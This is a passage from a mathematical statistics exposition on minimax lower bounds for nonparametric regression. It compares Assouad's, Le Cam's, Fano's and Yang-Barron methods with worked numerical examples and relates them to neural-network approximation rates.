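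For the ten tents from before, with $n=1{,}000$, $\sigma=1$, $h=0.1$ and $A=0.05$, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by 0.144, and the true value is about 0.115. The lower bound is $0.00021\times0.856\approx0.00018$. The half-height estimator has risk 0.00021, so the lemma's bound is within 15% of the minimax risk for this hypercube. A different grid gives a larger bound for the Lipschitz class.

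Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on TV once the KL divergence reaches 2, because its upper bound is then at least 1. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, instead use the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, whose bound stays below 1 for every finite divergence. At a divergence of 3 it gives $1-\mathrm{TV}\ge0.025$, which would still yield a small positive lower bound.

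### The same lemma for overlapping Gaussians

The second step of the proof fails for Gaussian bumps because the function inside cell j also depends on the neighbours' digits. We therefore count wrong digits first and convert the count to squared error afterwards. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) gives Assouad's 1983 inequality in this form, for the Hamming distance between the true string and a guess $\hat\omega$. Let TV be the largest total variation distance between the data distributions of two strings that differ in a single digit. By the pairing argument, each digit of any guess is wrong with probability at least $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$ on average over the hypercube, so the expected number of wrong digits is at least $\tfrac M2(1-\mathrm{TV})$.

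To get a guess from an estimator, let $\hat\omega$ be the string whose function lies closest to $\hat f$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|f_{\hat\omega}-f_\omega\|\le\|f_{\hat\omega}-\hat f\|+\|\hat f-f_\omega\|\le2\|\hat f-f_\omega\| .$$

The squared error is hence at least a quarter of $\|f_{\hat\omega}-f_\omega\|^2$. For Gaussians with standard deviation h/4, the eigenvalue bound says that this squared distance on the cube is at least $0.958^d$ times $A^2h^d\kappa$ for each wrong digit, with $\kappa=(\sqrt\pi/4)^d$. Combining the two gives

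$$R_n(\mathcal F)\ \ge\ 0.958^d\,\frac{A^2\kappa}{8}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{nA^2h^d\kappa}{4\sigma^2}}\right).$$

Compared with the bound for disjoint bumps of the same norm, this one is multiplied by 1/2 because of the triangle inequality and by $0.958^d$ because of the overlap. Neither factor depends on n or h, so overlap cannot change the rate.

*Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) has a sharper variant of Assouad's lemma. For each digit j, it compares two averaged data distributions, one over all strings with the digit on and one over all strings with it off. This is closer to the actual estimation problem, because the estimator isn't given the other digits. For disjoint bumps the bound doesn't improve, since samples in other cells carry no information about digit j in either version. For Gaussian bumps, which overlap, it can improve slightly, because uncertainty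 about the neighbouring digits makes digit j harder to test.

### Le Cam's method and the single bump

The argument inside one cell works just as well for any two functions $g_0$ and $g_1$ in the class, with the whole cube in place of the cell:

$$\max_{i=0,1}\mathbb E_{g_i}\|\hat f-g_i\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{\|g_0-g_1\|^2}{4}\,(1-\mathrm{TV}).$$

This is Le Cam's two-point method, which came first. *Two New Families of Local Asymptotically Minimax Lower Bounds in Parameter Estimation* (2024) describes Assouad's hypercube as extending Le Cam's test, a decade later, from two points to many.

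The method suits errors measured at a single point x. The algebra is unchanged, except that the difference $g_1(x)-g_0(x)$ replaces the norm. The November 2026 paper *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* fits a separate small network around each query point, and it uses a two-point bound to show that its rate at the query point is optimal up to logarithmic factors. This is the one-bump construction described earlier, with inputs on a $d^*$-dimensional surface and Hölder smoothness $\alpha\le1$. The targets have Hölder constant $L_0$ and are bounded by B. One of the two functions is zero, and the bump in the other is a cone with its tip at x,

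$$g_1(z)=a\,h^\alpha\max\!\Big(1-\frac{\|z-x\|}{h},\,0\Big),\qquad a=\min(L_0,B).$$

The cone belongs to the class for every $h\le1$. Its slope $ah^{\alpha-1}$ keeps the change in its value small enough between two points closer than $h$, and its height $ah^\alpha$ does so between two points further apart.

Let $c_1$ be a constant such that an input falls within distance r of x with probability at most $c_1r^{d^*}$, for small r. The divergence is then at most $a^2c_1nh^{2\alpha+d^*}/(2\sigma^2)$. The paper chooses h to make this 1/2, Pinsker's inequality gives $\mathrm{TV}\le1/2$, and for large n the result is

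$$\sup_f\ \mathbb E_f|\hat f(x)-f(x)|^2\ \ge\ \frac{a^2}{16}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{a^2c_1n}\right)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+d^*)}.$$

The constant 16 comes from the version of the argument that first turns the estimator into a test. Keeping both errors, as the proof above does, gives 8.

Suppose 1,000 inputs are uniform on [0,1], with $\alpha=a=\sigma=1$ and x well inside the interval, so that $c_1=2$. The formula for h gives 0.079. About 159 samples fall within h of x, and the average of their noise has standard deviation 0.079, the same as the height of the cone. The lower bound at x is 0.0004.

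For integrated error the same pair gives a very weak bound, because a narrow bump adds little to an average over the whole input space. The cone's squared norm is $2h^3/3\approx0.0003$, so the two-point bound is below 0.0001. Choosing other functions doesn't help much. With Pinsker's inequality, the bound for any pair is $\sigma^2u^2(1-u)/n$, where $u=\sqrt{n\|g_0-g_1\|^2/(4\sigma^2)}$. This is largest at $u=2/3$, where it equals $4\sigma^2/(27n)$, or 0.00015 for 1,000 samples in any dimension. Assouad's lemma avoids this limit by running the test in all $h^{-d}$ cells at once.

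Le Cam's method also has a version that compares the average data distributions of two groups of functions. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) notes that this "convex hull" method contains both the two-point bound and Assouad's lemma, but not Fano's method, which measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of total variation. Groups are useful when the quantity of interest is one number. For instance, to test whether the target is zero, one can compare the zero function with a random pattern of bumps and dips. If a cell contains only one sample, that sample's response has mean zero under both alternatives, so it helps distinguish them far less than it would if the pattern were known.

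### Bounds that hold with high probability

These bounds all concern error averaged over data sets, which can hide rare but very large errors. Ma and colleagues illustrate this by estimating a mean from n observations of variance at most $\sigma^2$. The sample mean has the smallest worst-case expected squared error, $\sigma^2/n$, but for some heavy-tailed distributions its squared error is of order $\sigma^2/(n\eta)$ with probability $\eta$. The median-of-means estimator splits the data into groups and takes the median of the group averages. Its squared error is at most of order $\sigma^2\log(1/\eta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. Median-of-means is therefore the better choice when rare large errors matter, although expected error favours the sample mean.

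Ma and colleagues therefore study the error level that an estimator exceeds with probability $\eta$ in the worst case. Their version of Le Cam's lemma applies when the divergence between two distributions is below $\log\frac1{4\eta(1-\eta)}$. In the regression model, we can therefore choose two functions whose squared distance is just under $\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac1{4\eta(1-\eta)}$. For at least one of them, any estimator has a squared error of at least about a quarter of that squared distance with probability at least $\eta$. For $\eta=0.01$, this error is $1.6\sigma^2/n$, ten times the best two-point bound on the expected error.

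In several of their examples, the worst-case quantile is the sum of a term that depends on $\eta$ and the ordinary minimax risk. Two functions are enough to bound the first term but not the second. They handle the second with Fano's method or with a theorem that converts bounds on the expected error into bounds on the quantile.

### Fano's method

Fano's method replaces the M separate tests with one test that has many possible answers. It needs a collection of functions in which every pair is far apart, so we can't use the full hypercube, where neighbouring corners differ in only one cell. By the Varshamov-Gilbert lemma, we can keep at least $2^{M/8}$ of the $2^M$ corners so that any two differ in at least $M/8$ cells.

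The lemma follows from a greedy selection. We pick a string, discard every string that differs from it in fewer than M/8 cells, and repeat with the remaining strings until none is left. A standard count shows that each step discards at most $2^{0.544M}$ of the $2^M$ strings, so the selection lasts at least $2^{0.456M}$ steps, which is more than the lemma requires. With 100 cells, this gives over $5\times10^{13}$ strings, any two of which differ in at least 13 cells.

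Any two distinct functions in the selection have squared distance at least $A^2\kappa/8$. Let $\hat\omega$ be the selected string whose function is nearest to $\hat f$. If $\hat\omega$ is wrong, the distance from $\hat f$ to the true function is at least half the minimum distance between selected functions, so the squared error is at least $A^2\kappa/32$.

Fano's inequality bounds the chance that $\hat\omega$ is right. Draw $\omega$ uniformly from the N selected strings. Naming it takes $\log N$ units of information, and the data supply I of them on average, where I is the mutual information between the string and the data. Suppose the guess is wrong with probability p. Knowing the guess, we need at most $\log2$ more units to learn whether it is right and, in the fraction p of cases where it is not, at most $\log N$ to learn the true string. So $\log N-I\le\log2+p\log N$, which rearranges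 to

$$p\ \ge\ 1-\frac{I+\log2}{\log N}.$$

The mutual information is the average divergence from each string's data distribution to their common average, and replacing the common average by any other distribution Q can only increase it. A good Q is the distribution of the data when every bump has half its height. That function is at squared distance $A^2\kappa/4$ from every corner, so $I\le nA^2\kappa/(8\sigma^2)$. Comparing with a corner such as the zero function instead would allow squared distances of up to $A^2\kappa$ and make the bound on I four times as large. With $N\ge2^{M/8}$ and $M=h^{-d}$, we get

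$$p\ \ge\ 1-\frac{nA^2h^d\kappa}{\sigma^2\log2}-\frac8M .$$

The quantity $nA^2h^d\kappa/\sigma^2$ also appears in Assouad's lemma, so the two methods give the same rate, but with different constants. When this quantity is 1/15 and there are 1,000 cells, Fano's method shows that the squared error is at least $A^2\kappa/32$ with probability 0.90 for a target drawn at random from the selection, so the expected error is at least $0.028A^2\kappa$. Assouad's lemma gives $0.218A^2\kappa$, nearly eight times as much.

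On the other hand, Assouad's lemma gives a much weaker probability bound than Fano's 0.90. Projecting any estimator onto the functions $A\sum_jt_j\varphi_j$ with each $t_j$ between 0 and 1 never increases the error at a corner of the hypercube, and it caps the squared error at $A^2\kappa$. Since the squared error still averages $0.218A^2\kappa$, it must be above $A^2\kappa/32$ with probability at least 0.19. The conversion theorem of Ma and colleagues covers this kind of step in general, so Assouad's lemma does lead to high-probability bounds.

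Fano's method is also the better choice when the error does not split over cells, as with the largest error anywhere in the cube. Two corners of the hypercube are at the same maximum distance whether they differ in one cell or in all of them. Fano's method can instead use M functions, each with one bump of height A in a different cell. Any two are at maximum distance A, and the divergence from each to the zero function is $nA^2h^d\kappa/(2\sigma^2)$. With a million cells, $\log M$ is 13.8, and the probability of a wrong guess stays above one half as long as $nA^2h^d\kappa$ is below about $12\sigma^2$. Assouad's bound is already zero at $4\sigma^2$. The bumps can be taller here because, among a million empty cells, noise alone will make a few look as if they contain one. This is why minimax rates for the maximum error carry an extra power of $\log n$.

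Zhou applies Fano's method to the grid of bumps added to a fixed predictor $f_0$. The input density only has to lie between two positive constants, which change the distances and divergences by constant factors. The bump amplitude A can be at most a multiple of $h^\beta$, because of the smoothness condition, and at most a multiple of r, because the target lies within $L^2$ distance r of $f_0$. When r is above a threshold of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, the smoothness limit is the stricter one and gives the classical rate. Below the threshold, A can be of order r with a grid fine enough that n samples cannot reliably identify the bumps and coarse enough to satisfy the smoothness condition. The lower bound is then of order $r^2$, and returning $f_0$ unchanged achieves this order. So when $f_0$ is already this close to the target, no method can use n samples to improve the worst case by more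 than a constant factor.

### Yang and Barron: entropy without bumps

In Fano's method, the hypercube supplies many well-separated functions and a bound on the mutual information. Yang and Barron showed in 1999 that the metric entropy of the class can supply both. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every member of $\mathcal F$ is within $L^2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The packing number $D(\delta)$ is the largest number of members of $\mathcal F$ with all pairwise distances at least $\delta$. They satisfy $N(\varepsilon)\le D(\varepsilon)\le N(\varepsilon/2)$, a standard relation used in *The art of BART* (2020), which studies regression with sums of trees. Bounds on one number therefore give bounds on the other.

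For the mutual information, let Q be the average of the data distributions of the $N(\varepsilon)$ covering functions. Take any target f and the covering function g nearest to it. The density of Q is at least $1/N(\varepsilon)$ times the density of the data under g. The divergence from f to Q is therefore at most $\log N(\varepsilon)$ plus the divergence from f to g, and the latter is at most $n\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Fano's inequality on a largest packing now gives

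$$p\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)+\log2}{\log D(\delta)} .$$

If $p\ge1/2$, the risk is at least $\delta^2/8$.

Suppose $\log N(\varepsilon)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-q}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The two main terms in the numerator balance when $n\varepsilon^2$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-q}$, that is, when $\varepsilon^2$ is of order $n^{-2/(2+q)}$. Setting $\delta$ to a small enough multiple of $\varepsilon$ makes the denominator twice the numerator, so the lower bound is also of order $n^{-2/(2+q)}$. *The art of BART* uses this method, with a rate that solves $\log D(\gamma)=n\gamma^2$. The targets there depend on $d$ of $p$ coordinates, and the packing number is at least $\binom pd$ times that of a class with the relevant coordinates known, so not knowing which coordinates matter adds at least $\log\binom pd$ to the entropy.

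For the Hölder class, $q=d/\beta$, and the recipe gives Stone's rate. The calculation uses no bumps, but the usual proof that the class has so many well-separated members applies the Varshamov-Gilbert lemma to a grid of bumps, which selects at least $2^{M/8}$ functions separated by a distance of order $h^\beta$. The recipe is practical because the entropy of many classes is already in the literature. *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences and applications* (2010) notes that it can often be found in results from approximation theory, for density estimation as well as regression. Ma and Yang use this approach, together with Fano's inequality, for spectral Barron functions.

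The method needs an upper bound on the covering number and a lower bound on the packing number, and any gap between them weakens the result. Say the packing entropy is at least of order $\delta^{-q}$, but the best known covering bound has an extra factor, $\varepsilon^{-q}\log^a(1/\varepsilon)$. The numerator is then too large by a power of $\log n$, and $\delta$ has to shrink until the denominator catches up. Working through the exponents, the lower bound becomes

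$$n^{-2/(2+q)}\,(\log n)^{-4a/(q(2+q))} .$$

For the Lipschitz class on an interval ($q=1$) with $a=1$, the loss is a factor of $(\log n)^{4/3}$, or about 33 at a million samples. This loss comes entirely from the loose covering bound, not from the difficulty of the problem. Assouad's lemma avoids it because it uses no covering.

A more serious failure occurs in classes with finitely many parameters. If $D$ bounded numbers describe the target, as for a network of fixed size, the entropy is typically of order $D\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and halving $\varepsilon$ barely changes it. With $\varepsilon^2=1/n$ the numerator is about $\tfrac12D\log n$. Making the denominator twice as large requires $\delta$ of order $1/n$, which gives a lower bound of order $n^{-2}$, whereas the true minimax risk is usually of order $1/n$. *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences and applications* credits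 Yang and Barron with observing that their bound is suboptimal in some problems.

The standard fix is to apply the argument to a small part of the class where all functions are close together. The common part of the divergence then no longer includes the information needed to locate that region. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) uses a version of the theorem for an arbitrary subset of the distributions on K outcomes and obtains the parametric rate K/n. In regression, *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming* (2010) relies on the entropy growing as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, the condition under which the simple recipe works.

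### Choosing among the four

According to *Statistical Inference in the Differential Privacy Model* (2021), Le Cam's method is usually used for tests and for estimating single numbers computed from a distribution, while Fano's and Assouad's are used for estimating a whole distribution. Regression functions belong in the second group. The last column of the table applies each method to the example of ten tents and 1,000 samples. Le Cam's method uses one tent, and Fano's uses the 512 strings with an even number of tents, any two of which differ in at least two cells.

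| Method | What the proof needs | What it yields | Main limitation | Bound for ten tents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Cam | two functions that are hard to tell apart | full rate at a point, and tail bounds | at most about $0.15\sigma^2/n$ for integrated error | 0.00002 |
| Assouad | a hypercube and an error that adds up over its digits | expected error with a good constant | weaker control of probabilities | 0.00018 |
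| Fano | many functions, all far apart in some distance | a large error with high probability | smaller constants | 0.00004 |
| Yang-Barron | upper and lower bounds on the metric entropy | the rate for a whole class | loses logarithms if the entropy bounds are loose | no explicit functions |

Choosing strings that are farther apart raises the constant in Fano's bound somewhat. For integrated squared error on a grid of bumps, Assouad's lemma is the simplest of the four methods and gives the largest constant. The Yang-Barron method is more attractive for a network class whose entropy is already known, particularly if the norm that defines the class is too large for a full grid of bumps.

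## Choosing the bandwidth, and how fitted networks match the bound

Assouad's lemma gives a lower bound for every grid of disjoint bumps, whatever their amplitude A and bandwidth h. In a Hölder class the largest allowed A is a multiple of $h^\beta$. With A set to that maximum, only h is left to choose, and a good choice gives Stone's rate.

### Solving for the bandwidth

From here on, L is the radius of the Hölder class (the C of the definition above). We scale the bump K so that every function in the hypercube belongs to the class when $A=Lh^\beta$ and $h\le1$. Substituting this amplitude into the lemma's bound gives

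$$R_n\ \ge\ \frac{L^2h^{2\beta}\kappa}{4}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{nL^2h^{2\beta+d}\kappa}{4\sigma^2}}\right).$$

The factor in front grows with h, but the bracket shrinks, and beyond some h it is negative and the bound is useless. A convenient compromise is $nA^2h^d\kappa=\sigma^2$, which makes the bracket exactly 1/2. Solving for h gives

$$h=\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{nL^2\kappa}\right)^{1/(2\beta+d)},$$

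and the bound becomes

$$R_n\ \ge\ \frac{L^2\kappa h^{2\beta}}{8}=\frac18\,(L^2\kappa)^{d/(2\beta+d)}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

When only $n$ varies, the minimax risk over the Hölder class cannot fall faster than $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. The bound scales with the radius $L$ as $L^{2d/(2\beta+d)}$, the factor that Kohler and colleagues point out.

A grid needs a whole number of cells per axis, so we round 1/h up to the next integer. This shrinks h by less than a factor of 2, which lowers the bound by at most a factor of $4^\beta$ and does not change the rate. The condition $h\le1$ also requires $n\ge\sigma^2/(L^2\kappa)$. Maximising the bound over h exactly puts the square root at $4\beta/(6\beta+d)$ instead of 1/2. For Lipschitz functions, this improves the bound by 2% in one dimension and 19% in ten.

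### An example with 12,000 samples

Take $d=1$ and $\beta=L=\sigma=1$, and let K be the tent $\max(\tfrac12-|u|,0)$, which has slope 1 and squared norm $\kappa=1/12$. With $n=12{,}000$, the condition $nh^3/12=1$ gives $h=0.1$. There are ten cells, each with about 1,200 samples, and each bump is 0.05 high at its peak. The lower bound is

$$R_n\ \ge\ \frac{0.1^2}{12\times8}\approx1.04\times10^{-4}.$$

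The condition on h makes the root-mean-square height of a bump over its cell, $0.1/\sqrt{12}\approx0.029$, equal to the standard deviation of the average noise in 1,200 samples, $1/\sqrt{1200}\approx0.029$. If the tenth bump was equally likely to be present or absent, an analyst who knew the other nine digits would still be wrong about it 31% of the time.

The next table keeps the 12,000 samples and changes the grid.

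| Cells | Peak height of a bump | Square-root term | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.18 | 0.000043 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.000104 |
| 9 | 0.056 | 0.59 | 0.000107 |
| 8 | 0.063 | 0.70 | 0.000098 |
| 7 | 0.071 | 0.85 | 0.000062 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 1.08 | none |

The bound weakens gradually if the cells are too narrow, but it becomes vacuous if they are even slightly too wide. With 1,000 samples, the ten tents of the earlier example gave a bound of 0.00018, and four wider tents give 0.00056.

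Gaussian bumps do almost as well as tents. The steepest slope of $e^{-8u^2}$ is 2.43, so setting $A=h/2.43$ keeps the functions Lipschitz and makes $A^2\kappa$ equal to $0.075h^2$, compared with $0.083h^2$ for the tent. With ten cells, the version of Assouad's lemma for overlapping Gaussians gives a lower bound of 0.000047. Most of the loss comes from the triangle inequality used in that version.

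In his course slides *Nonparametric Methods*, Kandasamy applies Fano's method to the same tents and obtains the same rate. His bandwidth is $(0.52\,\sigma^2/(L^2n))^{1/3}$, while the bandwidth for Assouad's lemma has 12 in place of 0.52. His lower bound is about 65 times smaller than the one from Assouad's lemma.

### Ten dimensions

In higher dimensions a suitable bump is the pyramid $K(u)=\max(\tfrac12-\|u\|_\infty,0)$, whose value depends only on the largest absolute coordinate of $u$. Its squared norm is $1/(2(d+1)(d+2))$, which is 1/12 for $d=1$ and 1/264 for $d=10$. For $d=10$, scaling the pyramid to height 1 raises its squared norm to 1/66, about 900 times that of a product of ten tents of height 1.

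With $\beta=L=\sigma=1$ and $d=10$, the condition on $h$ becomes $nh^{12}=264$. A bandwidth of 1/2 requires 1.08 million samples, and a bandwidth of 1/4 requires 4.4 billion. Halving $h$ therefore requires $2^{12}=4{,}096$ times as much data but divides the error bound by only 4. In one dimension, halving $h$ requires 8 times as much data.

Halving $h$ requires $2^{2\beta+d}$ times as much data and divides the bound by $4^\beta$. Both factors grow with the smoothness $\beta$. For $\beta=d=10$, halving $h$ requires about a billion times as much data and divides the bound by about a million.

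### Two trade-offs that meet at the same h

The bandwidth h in these calculations is used only in the proof, not to fit anything, so a bad choice weakens the theorem without affecting any prediction. People often confuse this trade-off with the one in an upper bound, where the statistician picks the size of the cells or of the network before fitting, and a bad choice makes the estimates worse.

The simplest estimator to analyse divides [0,1] into cells of length h and predicts the average response in each cell. Its error has two main parts:

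- The function varies within a cell, and the estimate does not. If U and U′ are independent uniform points in the cell, the mean squared deviation of f from its average is $\tfrac12\mathbb E(f(U)-f(U'))^2$, which for a Lipschitz function is at most $L^2h^2/12$. A straight line of slope L attains this value.
- The noise does not average out completely. With $nh$ samples per cell it contributes about $\sigma^2/(nh)$.

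In the example with 12,000 samples and ten cells, both parts are 1/1200, so the total is 0.00167. The minimax risk for one-dimensional Lipschitz functions at this sample size is therefore between 0.000104 and 0.00167, which are a factor of 16 apart.

Both proofs compare $b(h)=L^2h^{2\beta}\kappa$, the squared size of the largest feature of width h that the class allows, with $v(h)=\sigma^2/(nh^d)$, the noise left after averaging over a cell. As h grows, b rises and v falls, so they cross once. The lower bound uses the largest b(h) that does not exceed v(h), which occurs at the crossing. The upper bound minimises $b(h)+v(h)$, up to constants, and this minimum is of the same order as the value at the crossing. Features wider than the crossing width stand out from the noise, so the estimator can fit them, and narrower ones are too small to add much error when it misses them. Zhou describes $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$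 as the finest scale that n samples can resolve.

In the one-dimensional example, both conditions give exactly $h=0.1$ because the factor 1/12 appears on both sides. Cruder bounds would change $h$ by a constant factor. Kandasamy averages all responses within distance $h$ of the query point, bounds the error by $L^2h^2+\sigma^2/(nh)$ plus a negligible term, and sets $h=(\sigma^2/(L^2n))^{1/3}$. For 12,000 samples, this gives $h=0.044$ and a guaranteed risk of 0.0038.

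The constants matter more in high dimension. For $d=10$ and 1.08 million samples, the lower bound is 0.00012, while averaging over the same 1,024 cells has risk at most 0.057, almost 500 times the lower bound. The rates agree, but the two theorems together give little information about the size of the error at any realistic $n$.

For $\beta>1$, cell averages are too crude, so the usual remedy is to fit a polynomial in each cell. The squared bias and variance still cross at the same bandwidth.

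### Width and weight size in place of cells

A neural network has no cells, so its upper bound needs another quantity in place of $h^{-d}$. Li and colleagues (September 2026) use the number of digits that the weights can hold.

They study targets with Hölder smoothness $\beta\le1$ and radius 1, and fully connected networks with at most 19 hidden layers, width at most N, and every weight and bias at most T in absolute value. The output is clipped to [−1, 1]. Their activation function equals $2^t-1$ for negative t and a triangular wave with period 2 and values between 0 and 1 for positive t. The estimator is any network in this class whose average squared error on the data is within 1/n of the smallest possible. Up to constants, its risk is at most

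$$\big[N^2\log(eNT)\big]^{-2\beta/d}+\frac{N^2\log(e\,nNT)}{n}.$$

The second term is the estimation error. Each network has on the order of $N^2$ weights, and rounding each weight to about $\log(nNT)$ digits changes the output by less than about $1/n$. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable networks is therefore at most of order $N^2\log(nNT)$.

The first term is the squared approximation error, which comes from an explicit construction. The construction divides the cube into cells so small that the target changes by at most $\varepsilon$ between the centres of neighbouring cells, which takes $h=\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$. It then rounds the target's value at each centre to a multiple of $\varepsilon$. Neighbouring rounded values differ by $-\varepsilon$, $0$ or $\varepsilon$, so after the first value in a row the network needs to store only one three-valued digit per cell. The early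 layers compute which cell contains the input, and the later layers recover that cell's rounded value. A continuous network can't jump at a cell boundary, so it interpolates there on strips thin enough to make their error negligible.

The table thus takes about $h^{-d}=\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ digits. If $S=N^2\log(eNT)$ is the number of digits that the network can store, its error is of order $S^{-\beta/d}$. Writing $S=h^{-d}$ turns the approximation error into $h^{2\beta}$ and the estimation error into $1/(nh^d)$, apart from a logarithm. These are the two terms of the cell-average estimator. They balance at

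$$S=n^{d/(2\beta+d)},\qquad h=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)},$$

and the risk is of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, which matches the lower bound.

The estimation error has $\log(nNT)$ where S has $\log(NT)$, but the extra $\log n$ does not break the match on the balancing curve. If $N^2$ is larger than $\sqrt S$, then N is at least a fixed power of n, so $\log n$ is at most a constant times $\log N$. If $N^2$ is smaller than $\sqrt S$, then $N^2\log n$ is much smaller than S.

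Many pairs $(N, T)$ have the same $S$, and all of them reach the minimax rate. At one extreme, $T=1$ and $N$ grows like $n^{d/(4\beta+2d)}/\sqrt{\log n}$. At the other, the width stays at $2d+3$ and $\log T$ grows like $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$. Li and colleagues prove a parallel result for networks that store each weight in $B$ bits, where the condition is $N^2B=n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ up to constants. Two bits are enough, with every weight equal to −1, 0 or 1.

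The table gives points on both curves for a billion samples and Lipschitz functions of one variable, with all constants set to 1, so S = 1,000.

| Width N | Weight bound T | Bits per weight B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.7\times10^{16}$ | 40 |
| 10 | 810 | 10 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 22 | too wide for any $T\ge1$ | 2 |

ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot make this exchange, because width and depth limit the number of linear pieces and scaling up the weights does not add any. Their worst-case error is at least of order $[N^2\log(eN)]^{-\beta/d}$ even with unlimited weights. A triangular wave, by contrast, oscillates more often as its input weight grows, so a fixed architecture can represent more detail. Without a cap on T, though, the class would be too rich for any guarantee based on its size.

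Bumps can also be used to prove that the approximation error cannot be smaller. Li and colleagues build a hypercube of functions, in any dimension, from the pyramid in the ten-dimensional example, leaving gaps of three bump widths between neighbours. The gaps make the Hölder condition easy to check, but the bumps cover only a fraction $4^{-d}$ of the cube. The Varshamov-Gilbert lemma selects exponentially many well-separated functions. If the networks approximated all of these with error below a constant times $[N^2\log(eNT)]^{-\beta/d}$, there would have to be at least as many distinguishable networks as functions, which the digit count rules out. This holds for every fixed activation function that satisfies a Hölder condition, at any fixed depth.

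The same limit follows quickly from the minimax bound. Suppose networks with S digits had squared approximation error $S^{-2\gamma/d}$ for some $\gamma>\beta$. Balancing this error against S/n would give, up to logarithmic factors, the rate $n^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+d)}$, which is faster than any estimator can achieve. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* uses this argument to show that smaller networks could not approximate as well as the ones it constructs.

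These results concern the best-fitting network in the class, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to find. A weight of $10^{16}$ is unusable in practice, and Li and colleagues list stable training algorithms as an open problem. The constants are also very large. One term in their explicit inequality is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable networks times $(83+37\sigma^2)/n$. For the smallest class that the theorem allows in one dimension, with $N=5$ and $T=1$, this term is about 2,800 at 12,000 samples, while no clipped prediction can have a squared error above 4. Reducing the term to 0.04 takes about a billion samples. The theorem establishes the exponent, but averaging over ten cells has a far better guarantee at any ordinary sample size.

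### How earlier proofs lost logarithms

Earlier theorems for ReLU networks reached the minimax exponent but had extra powers of $\log n$. The bound for sparse networks in the 2017 paper just mentioned has a factor of $\log^3 n$. At a million samples that is about 2,600, which raises the one-dimensional Lipschitz rate from 0.0001 to 0.26. Another analysis had a factor of $(\log n)^6$, about 7 million at the same sample size. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) removed the $(\log n)^6$ factor for Lipschitz functions of one variable by counting distinguishable networks more precisely.

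Part of the loss came from unused capacity in the constructions. A ReLU network with fixed depth, width N and weights at most polynomial in N can encode of order $N^2\log N$ digits. Several constructions used only about $N^2$ of them and had an error of order $N^{-2\beta/d}$. The estimation error of least squares still grows with the total number of digits, so balancing it against the approximation error gives $(\log n/n)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. In the one-dimensional Lipschitz case with a million samples, the loss is a factor of about 6. As late as November 2026, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) derived a rate with $\log^3n/n$ in place of $\log n/n$, for dense networks whose weights stay bounded as n grows. The paper presents this as an illustration of its covering bound and does not claim that the rate is new.

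For smoother targets, the network has to store several Taylor coefficients per cell. Nagler attributes the remaining logarithmic factors to storing each coefficient separately, which takes about $\log K$ digits when there are $K$ cells per axis. At the optimal resolution, the number of cells is of the order of the network's capacity, which leaves room for only a constant number of digits per cell. But the coefficients of a smooth function vary smoothly from cell to cell, so their higher-order differences are small. Nagler's network stores each difference in a single digit and reconstructs the coefficients by summing. This removes the logarithms for ordinary ReLU networks with bounded weights, for every $\beta>0$ and with no constraint linking width and depth. The result of Li and colleagues covers only $\beta\le1$ and needs an unusual activation function, but it shows how far larger weights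 can replace width.

### When smoothness is not what limits the bumps

In all these calculations the amplitude was $Lh^\beta$ because only the Hölder condition restricted it. Other restrictions change the answer. One example is the problem of Zhou from the previous section, where the target lies within $L^2$ distance r of a fixed predictor $f_0$ and r therefore caps the amplitude as well. Only the correction $f-f_0$ has to be smooth, and $f_0$ itself can be arbitrary. The lower bounds for large and small r combine, up to constants, into

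$$\min\big(r^2,\ n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}\big).$$

In the example with 12,000 samples, ten tents with peak height 0.05 have total $L^2$ norm 0.029 when all of them are present. If r is at least 0.029, the extra condition excludes none of the 1,024 functions, and the bound is still 0.000104. If r = 0.01, the bumps have to be lower, which also makes them harder to detect, so more than one value of h works. Any grid of 2 to 28 cells keeps the functions Lipschitz and the bracket above 1/2. With 25 cells, Assouad's lemma gives 0.000022. Returning $f_0$ without looking at the data has risk at most 0.0001, so 12,000 labelled samples can improve the worst case by a factor of at most about 4.5. As r increases towards 0.029, the range of suitable grids narrows until only the ten-cell grid is left.

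The learner usually does not know r, so Zhou splits the data, fits a correction to the differences $Y_i-f_0(X_i)$ on one part, and uses the other part to choose between $f_0$ and the corrected predictor. The risk is at most a constant times the minimax expression, plus a term of order 1/n from the selection step. That term is negligible when r is large, but it exceeds $r^2$ once r falls below about $n^{-1/2}$, so the upper and lower bounds do not match when $f_0$ is very accurate.

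The appendix of that paper has a gap in the proof of the selection step. Its concentration argument supports an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, not $1/n$. However, the main theorem allows the selected predictor's error to exceed the better candidate's by a factor of $1+\gamma$, and a standard argument then gives $1/n$, so the rate still holds.

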